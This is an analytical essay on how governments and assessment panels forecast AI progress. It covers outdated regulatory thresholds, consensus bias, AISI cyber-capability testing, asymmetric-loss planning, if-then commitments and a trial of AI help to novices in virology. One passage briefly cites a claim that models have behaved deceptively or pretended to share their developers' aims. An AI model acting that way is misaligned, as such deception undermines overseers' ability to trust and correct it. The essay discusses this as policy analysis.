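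The final Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train it. That threshold began to go out of date almost immediately. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, so the amount of training was becoming a less complete guide to what a model could do. The legislators had allowed for such changes by letting the Commission amend the threshold without a new law. This power is a good remedy for an outdated threshold, but it would not have helped with the omission of 2021, because there was no threshold to amend.

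In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked a group of computer scientists whether AI could answer each question in its international test of adult skills, and it repeated the exercise in 2021. In the second round, the experts judged that AI could answer about 80 per cent of the reading questions, up from 55 per cent in 2016, and about two thirds of the numeracy questions. The OECD published the 2021 ratings in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

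The experts had to imagine what a team could build for the test with existing techniques, which made sense when each task needed its own system. By the time the ratings came out, anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could have typed in a similar question and read the answer. The experts' forecast has proved much more accurate than their description. Most expected AI to manage both whole tests by 2026, which looks about right.

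In June 2025 the OECD introduced capability indicators that rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving and manipulation of objects. Each scale has five levels, with human-like ability at the top. The ratings described systems of late 2024, before o3 was available. Broad levels go out of date more slowly than test scores, but they also conceal progress, since a system can improve a great deal without reaching the next level.

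The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, published in the spring of 2021, distinguished narrow AI from a future general AI, as earlier official reports had. AI had not changed much between the report's drafting and its publication, but American officials were still using it in 2024, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models had come out. In August 2025 the office that oversees the council announced that it was closing the group responsible for the report, and it did not publish the edition due that year.

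| Document | Evidence runs to | Published | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | 5 December 2024 | January 2025 | OpenAI had announced o3 |
| First update to that edition | About August 2025 | October 2025 | Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | METR had estimated a faster doubling time |
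| EU AI Act, proposal | No stated date | April 2021 | GPT-3 was ten months old and not covered |
| EU AI Act, final text | Agreed December 2023 | July 2024 | Little, but o1 followed two months later |
| OECD ratings on adult skills | Mostly 2021 | March 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared |
| OECD capability indicators | Late 2024 | June 2025 | OpenAI had released o3 |
| *Global Trends 2040* | Probably 2020 | Spring 2021 | Little, but no new edition followed |

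Most of these gaps are shorter than a year. Readers who know the cut-off date and have some idea of the rate of progress can roughly correct for them, but they cannot correct in the same way for a missing category, such as the general-purpose models that the Commission left out.

### Whether consensus makes the content more cautious

Drafting by committee might make a report too mild as well as out of date. The best-known version of this criticism comes from climate science, where Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that scientists tend towards the less alarming estimate, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They blamed scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. Scientists who follow these norms will want stronger evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one, so they will report fewer dramatic results,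 even when those results are true.

One of their cases was the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 report shows how the problem can arise. It projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The scientists had no agreed way to model a speed-up in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, so they used the rates from 1993 to 2003. They warned that the flow could change, but the headline range still relied on past rates for the ice flow, where a break from the trend was most worrying.

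dana1981 (2013), in *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama*, a summary on a climate website, explains that Brysse and colleagues drew on other researchers' evaluations of past projections. They did not score a list of forecasts chosen in advance, so their evidence has some of the weakness of a collection of intelligence failures. *Climate change prediction* itself acknowledges less frequent cases in which assessments predicted too much.

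Temperature forecasts give little support to the claim that climate scientists err towards less drama. In a later study, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global warming, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC projected about 0.3 degrees of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the world warmed more slowly. Any bias towards less drama therefore seems to affect poorly understood processes such as ice flow much more than climate forecasts in general. Even for those processes, immature models may explain as much of the underestimation as scientists' norms of restraint do.

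Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on AI assessments, but a rough comparison is possible because Bengio and his colleagues have written both with and without the panel. In the first edition, the panel said future progress could range from slow to extremely rapid. In his own note, Bengio wrote that progress might remain fast "or even accelerate". In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in their own names that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off. Four months later, the second edition said progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

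The comparison is imperfect because Bengio had seen o3's results when he wrote his note, and because opinion articles allow firmer language than reference works. Still, it suggests that the committee made the forecast vaguer without making it lower. That would be unsurprising, since the senior advisers to both editions included Hinton and Narayanan, who disagree strongly about how soon AI will transform society. The choice of the seven-month doubling time fits the least-drama account better, but that is only one example.

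If a panel writes that AI progress may be slow, steady or very fast but gives no probabilities, officials can pick whichever forecast suits the existing budget. The IPCC has since found a better way to report an uncertain danger. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. A panel on AI could also state the faster trend next to its central forecast and explain how much evidence supports it.

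### Testing the models directly

A body that tests models itself doesn't have to wait for others to publish. Companies often give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to a model before they release it. The British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that it wanted to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". The report it was announcing, AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on two years of research into more than 30 systems.

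AISI can also revise its estimates quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had been cut to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the new one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI did not know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

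These estimates are uncertain. They rest on few models, although leaving out any one of them would have kept the 4.7-month figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Only six of the tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and most of the completion times are expert estimates, not measurements. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, to compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

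AISI therefore needed harder tests, which also take time to build. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they more than double in that time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

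AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian. Drafting delay cannot explain this mistake, because AISI had the newest models, its own measurements and no need to agree its wording with 30 governments. Direct testing gave it an accurate picture of current AI systems, but its forecast was still too low. However, one prediction is weak evidence of a habit of underestimating progress, particularly when the people making it had just spent months trying to build a test that would last.

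The attack also took place under favourable conditions. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that nobody was defending the simulated network, and AISI tested the models with their usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. AISI nevertheless called its findings a lower bound on what the models could do. A panel with time to consult network defenders could better judge how much of this capability would work against a real company.

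### What slow agreement is good for

The best defence of committees is that governments that distrust one another can accept their findings. China nominated an expert to advise on both editions of Bengio's report, and Chinese officials would have less reason to accept a figure from a British government laboratory. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel on AI for the same reason. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, describing the panel's science as "drawn from every region, and available to every government".

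Taking longer to reach agreement does not guarantee that governments will accept a report. The United States had a representative on the panel for the first edition but is not among the countries listed in the second, although American companies build most of the leading models. The UN panel also acknowledges that by the time evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

Committees can also prevent false alarms. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs a website about the problems replied that the model had found solutions already in the published literature, and the executive deleted his post. METR took longer to correct its overestimates of recent time horizons. A panel that repeats such claims too soon has to retract them, and readers will take its later warnings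 less seriously.

In 2010, the IPCC had to withdraw a statement in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It had taken the date from a campaign group's publication that had not been peer reviewed. The mistake took up one paragraph in a report of almost a thousand pages, but critics used it to attack the whole assessment.

These cases justify checking, but not always a year's delay. The claim about Erdős's problems was discredited within days, and METR corrected its error within about two months of publishing the new estimates. Agreement among 30 governments is most valuable on questions that change slowly, such as which risks deserve attention and what counts as good evidence of them. Test scores need checking too, but a small team can do that and publish the results every few months, dating each measurement. Bengio did much the same in his note on o3, updating the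 scores himself and leaving the panel's conclusions unchanged.

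## Which error costs more

A forecast that puts an AI capability five years too late is as inaccurate as one that puts it five years too early, but a government may lose much more by acting on one than on the other. Statisticians call this asymmetric loss. People who fear AI usually assume that predicting too late a date is the worse error, and people who fear heavy regulation assume the opposite. Both groups can use the same mathematics, which separates their disagreement about how harmful each error is from their disagreement about when capabilities will arrive.

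### Planning for an uncertain date

Suppose a government has to be ready for an AI capability and nobody knows when it will arrive. Each year of being late costs *a*, and each year of being early costs *b*. *F*(*d*) is the probability that the capability arrives before date *d*.

If the government puts off its planning date d by one more day, there is a probability F(d) that the capability will already have arrived, and the delay then adds a day's worth of a. Otherwise the delay saves a day's worth of b. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as:

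b × (1 − F(d)) > a × F(d)

The two sides are equal at the best planning date, where:

F(d) = b / (a + b)

If preparing too late and preparing too early do equal harm, the government should plan for the median date. If preparing too late does three times as much harm as preparing too early, the government should plan for the 25th percentile, since 1/(3 + 1) is one quarter. This is the date by which the capability has a one-in-four chance of having arrived.

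Suppose that the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2028 and the start of 2048, and that each year late costs £3 million and each year early costs £1 million.

| Planning date | Percentile | Expected cost of lateness | Expected cost of earliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | £0 | £10.0m | £10.0m |
| 2033 | 25th | £1.9m | £5.6m | £7.5m |
| 2038 | 50th | £7.5m | £2.5m | £10.0m |
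| 2043 | 75th | £16.9m | £0.6m | £17.5m |

Planning for the median costs £2.5 million more than planning for the 25th percentile and is no better than getting ready immediately. If being early cost three times as much as being late, the best date would be 2043.

Once the planner has allowed for the unequal costs, however, a moderate bias in the forecast does about the same damage in either direction. A forecast five years too late moves the plan from 2033 to 2038, and one five years too early moves it to 2028. Each mistake costs £2.5 million. A late forecast is clearly worse only when the error is bigger. With a ten-year error, the total is £17.5 million for a late forecast and £15 million for an early one.

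Often an official only has to decide whether to adopt one measure. If the measure costs C and would prevent a loss L, which has a probability p of occurring without it, the official should act when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C / L

A security upgrade that costs £2 million and would prevent a £100 million loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. If the upgrade would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. The White House could therefore have paid for cheap precautions in 2016 without contradicting its own forecast.

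### Why the forecast should stay honest

If one error does more harm than the other, that is a reason to change the plan, but not to report an earlier date than the evidence supports. Suppose a cautious forecaster in the example shifts every date five years earlier, so that the reported median is 2033. An official who takes this at face value and then allows for the harm of being late will plan for 2028, which is as harmful as making no allowance at all. The harm from each error also differs between readers. A power grid operator may need to plan for the 5th percentile and an arts council for the 60th, and neither can if the forecaster has already adjusted the dates for somebody else.

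Fermi and Szilard's disagreement in 1939 was partly of this kind, since a physicist could have accepted both Fermi's low probability and Szilard's precautions.

*Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) describes an intelligence failure that honest forecasting of this kind might have made less damaging. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to go to war soon. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, rarely examined that assumption, and did not explain how heavily their conclusion depended on it. The agency later taught analysts to state such assumptions and list early signs that one was wrong. With that information, policymakers can prepare for the forecast to be wrong while analysts still give their best judgment.

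### What each error costs

Governments that underestimate AI progress write rules late, as the EU did when it had to add general-purpose models to its AI Act. They also have too little time to hire and train people. According to Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Anthropic said that its security and safety teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its own more capable models. A ministry that pays less and recruits more slowly than Anthropic would need to start hiring earlier.

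Physical defences can take longer still. Bengio and colleagues list several against biological attack, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new infections, cleaning indoor air and developing drugs that work against many viruses. A developer can publish a model in an afternoon, much faster than a country can refit its buildings. Most of these defences would also help against ordinary epidemics, so building them before AI makes them necessary wastes little money, which means b is small in the planning formula.

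Governments that expect too much can waste money and skilled people. Hospitals would be even shorter of radiologists today if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice. Leaders' attention is limited too, and Davis warns that they can do great harm by focusing on a threat that does not materialise and neglecting one that does.

Premature rules can also preserve an outdated idea of the technology. Bengio calls AI training "a moving target for regulation". A licensing system designed in 2018 would probably have covered programs for reading scans or sorting job applications, and its inspectors would have had the wrong skills for chatbots. Rules also favour large companies when compliance costs are fixed. An annual bill of £2 million is 20 per cent of revenue for a firm that earns £10 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns £10 billion. And restrictions can delay useful work, since some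 abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon also help medical research.

### Two reports that led to funding cuts

Governments paid for one kind of overestimate in the early years of AI research. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English. The project's leader thought practical translation might be three to five years away. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade, then appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the results.

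ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It found no shortage of human translators and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. American funding for machine translation research nearly stopped for more than a decade.

ALPAC's forecast was fairly accurate for general texts, although machine translation became useful sooner for limited purposes. A Canadian system was translating weather bulletins by 1977, but fluent translation of ordinary prose came only with the neural networks of the 2010s. Those networks needed more text and computing power than any 1960s budget could have bought, so another decade of spending at the old rate would probably have achieved little. But ALPAC had recommended that the government keep funding basic research on language and computers, as well as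 tools to help human translators. The agencies that withdrew funding were right to stop expecting a working translation service soon, but that was a weak reason to stop funding the research.

Britain made a broader cut. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, concluded in his 1973 report that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One of his main reasons was the "combinatorial explosion". With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a slightly larger one. The Science Research Council reduced its support, and only a few British universities continued substantial AI research.

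The British government had cut its funding after earlier promises failed. It began spending heavily on advanced computing again in 1983, partly because Japan had announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. That project also failed to reach its main goals before it ended in 1992.

Lighthill's forecast was right for the rest of the century, but the cut was harder to defend. Keeping a few research groups going costs little, and a government that disbands them loses people it cannot quickly replace. Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain. One career does not show that more money would have brought modern AI sooner, and the American government spent far more on AI in the 1980s without getting general-purpose systems. Ending most of the research was probably a mistake, but it did fairly little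 lasting harm because Britain could start again.

### Policies meant to suit either forecast

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council avoided choosing between the two errors by arguing that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligent AI were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

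If the council was right, a bad forecast would do almost no harm for some years. Part of the claim is convincing, because better computer security protects hospital records today and would make it harder for someone to steal a dangerous model later.

But because preparation takes time, the argument still depends on the forecast it appears to make unnecessary. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2025. An official who trusted them, and who thought being late was nine times as harmful as being early, should have planned for that date. If preparation took eight years, it had to start in 2017. An official who trusted the council's "at least decades", and read it as 2036 at the earliest, could have waited until 2028. The two officials might have bought the same kinds of things, but they would have needed very different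 budgets.

The council also considered only two possibilities, that fears of superintelligence were justified or that they weren't. The general-purpose models of the 2020s were not superintelligent, yet they created problems for which no existing regulator was clearly responsible. But a government testing institute would have had no such model to test in 2016. The council's claim was nearly right for the first few years and became a poor guide once language models improved.

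### The evidence dilemma and if-then commitments

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Law and secrecy make the wait longer. Researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons may break national security laws or publish something dangerous, so most test harmless substitute tasks.

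*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the dilemma and considers ways to produce evidence sooner, including requiring more openness from developers, giving outside researchers access to models and collecting reports of harm. These measures impose a fairly small burden if progress is slow and give earlier warning if it is fast, so they fit the council's argument better than most policies.

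An if-then commitment goes further by replacing the disputed date with a measurement. A company or government promises that certain protections will be in place if a model has a certain capability, and that it will delay the model if those protections aren't ready. The newsletter Transformer notes that this idea resembles a proposal by several prominent researchers for a blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses.

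Karnofsky uses the example of an AI model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. In his example, the developer must make sure that even a determined user would fail to get the advice, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

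People can accept this even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon will expect the protections soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than tests. The Carnegie Endowment essay presents this as a compromise, and working on it is a much better use of experts' time than trying to agree on a median date.

Measurement doesn't remove the need for forecasts, however, because protections take time to build and must be ready before a model is dangerous. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every four months and the protections take eight months to build. The company must then start building them when its models reach a quarter of the dangerous level. If it assumes that the ability doubles every eight months, it will wait until they reach half, and the protections will be four months late.

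The ideal test of whether an AI model could help novices build a weapon would be to have them try with its help, but that would be unethical. Most developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. Once a model passes, the developer has to run a slow and expensive trial or assume the model is dangerous.

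Competition can also lead companies to abandon their promises. Karnofsky thought early commitments might need an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to overtake the company. Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run and that regulation would have to follow.

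*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, complains that people get used to each new capability. It imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have now done these things or come close. Since nobody made that promise, hindsight may have influenced the choice of conditions. The milestones the White House published in 2016 are a better example, because researchers chose them in advance, but the government had not decided what it would do when AI reached them.

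### Caution about biology, and a trial

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates its biological and chemical capability as "High", a level the company reserves for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, and described the rating as precautionary. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

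OpenAI had some grounds for concern. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's earlier model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. They also cite an Anthropic study in which people got substantially more help from models without safeguards than from the internet on tasks that stood in for some of the steps towards a weapon. But neither study could show whether a novice with a model could do the physical work.

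Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters.

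The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted the results.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks, forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks, measured | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, measured | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Five people completed the core tasks without AI and four completed them with it. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, so experts overestimated its usefulness here, as they did in METR's trial of programmers. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

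This result is only weak evidence against a large effect. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. A non-significant result would occur about 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95 per cent of the time if it had no effect. The result should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling only from 50 per cent to about 40.

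Other results favoured AI slightly. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a combined analysis, which they planned only after seeing how few people succeeded, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case, since models and people's skill at using them will improve. GPT-5, which OpenAI also rated "High" as a precaution, was available for only about the last two weeks of the trial. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of models from 2026.

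The trial therefore lowers the estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong to act. Karnofsky cites an estimate that Covid-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year and would prevent a disaster of that size are worth having if the annual risk is above about 1 in 138,000, which is too small a risk for a trial with 153 people to rule out.

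A loss that large can justify almost any precaution, so the calculation needs a realistic estimate of how many attacks the safeguards would prevent. An attacker whom ChatGPT refuses may turn to a model that anyone can download, or may fail anyway for lack of equipment and materials. If the safeguards would stop only one in a hundred attacks, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,380. The case for OpenAI's filters remains fairly good, because the company can relax them later and most users never ask about viruses. The case for banning biological AI tools is much weaker, because a ban would hinder medical research far more than the filters do.

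Companies also need a way to end a precautionary rating. If a company rates a model "High" whenever it can't rule out danger, it will give nearly every later and better model the same rating, and a minister won't be able to use the rating to tell which model is dangerous. Larger trials, repeated with each generation of models, would give companies evidence for raising or lowering the rating.

### Which assumptions reverse the answer

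Whether to act early often depends less on the forecast than on whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a year of tests would settle the question. Waiting for the results would cost £10 million in lost benefits, while publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download would cause £200 million of damage. Publishing now has an expected cost of £20 million, so the developer should wait. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it after a month, the damage might be a twelfth as large, or about £17 million. The expected cost then falls below £2 million, so the developer should release the model now.

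Early action can also be hard to undo. A licensing system gives some officials and companies an interest in keeping it, and cancelling a training programme for doctors means fewer new doctors for years. Legislators can make a rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date.

A faster response also changes the best plan. A government with six months' warning will be a year late if it needs 18 months to act, but it can safely wait for the warning if it can act within six. In the first example, if better emergency preparation reduced the cost of a year's lateness from £3 million to £1 million, the best planning date would move from 2033 to 2038, and the expected cost would fall from £7.5 million to £5 million. This is the strongest argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, though it applies better to unemployment, which develops over years, than to a cyberattack that takes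 hours. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends introducing safety practices early and improving them through use, much as companies do with AI products. That practice should also shorten the response when a real danger appears.

Repeated false alarms are a reason to warn less often. Even if an official is right to act on every 2 per cent risk, about 49 in 50 of those actions will prove unnecessary. If each false alarm makes people 5 per cent less likely to heed the next one, only about 8 per cent will still be listening after 49. The official might protect more people by warning only about risks above 10 per cent, since about 63 per cent would still be listening after nine false alarms.

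Nobody has measured whether false alarms about AI make people less likely to act on later warnings, and the evidence from weather warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people left. Davis describes a proposal to judge warnings by whether the country was ready enough rather than by whether an attack surprised it. By that standard, an official who prepares for a 2 per cent risk has made no mistake if the event does not happen, though voters may still consider the preparation a mistake.

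False alarms damage credibility mainly when a measure depends on public belief. A company can improve its security or filter requests about viruses without persuading anyone that disaster is near, so a false alarm only wastes money and causes some inconvenience. A minister who asks people to change careers, or asks parliament for emergency powers, can do so only a few times. Governments should therefore act on a low probability of disaster when a measure doesn't need public belief, and wait for stronger evidence when it does.
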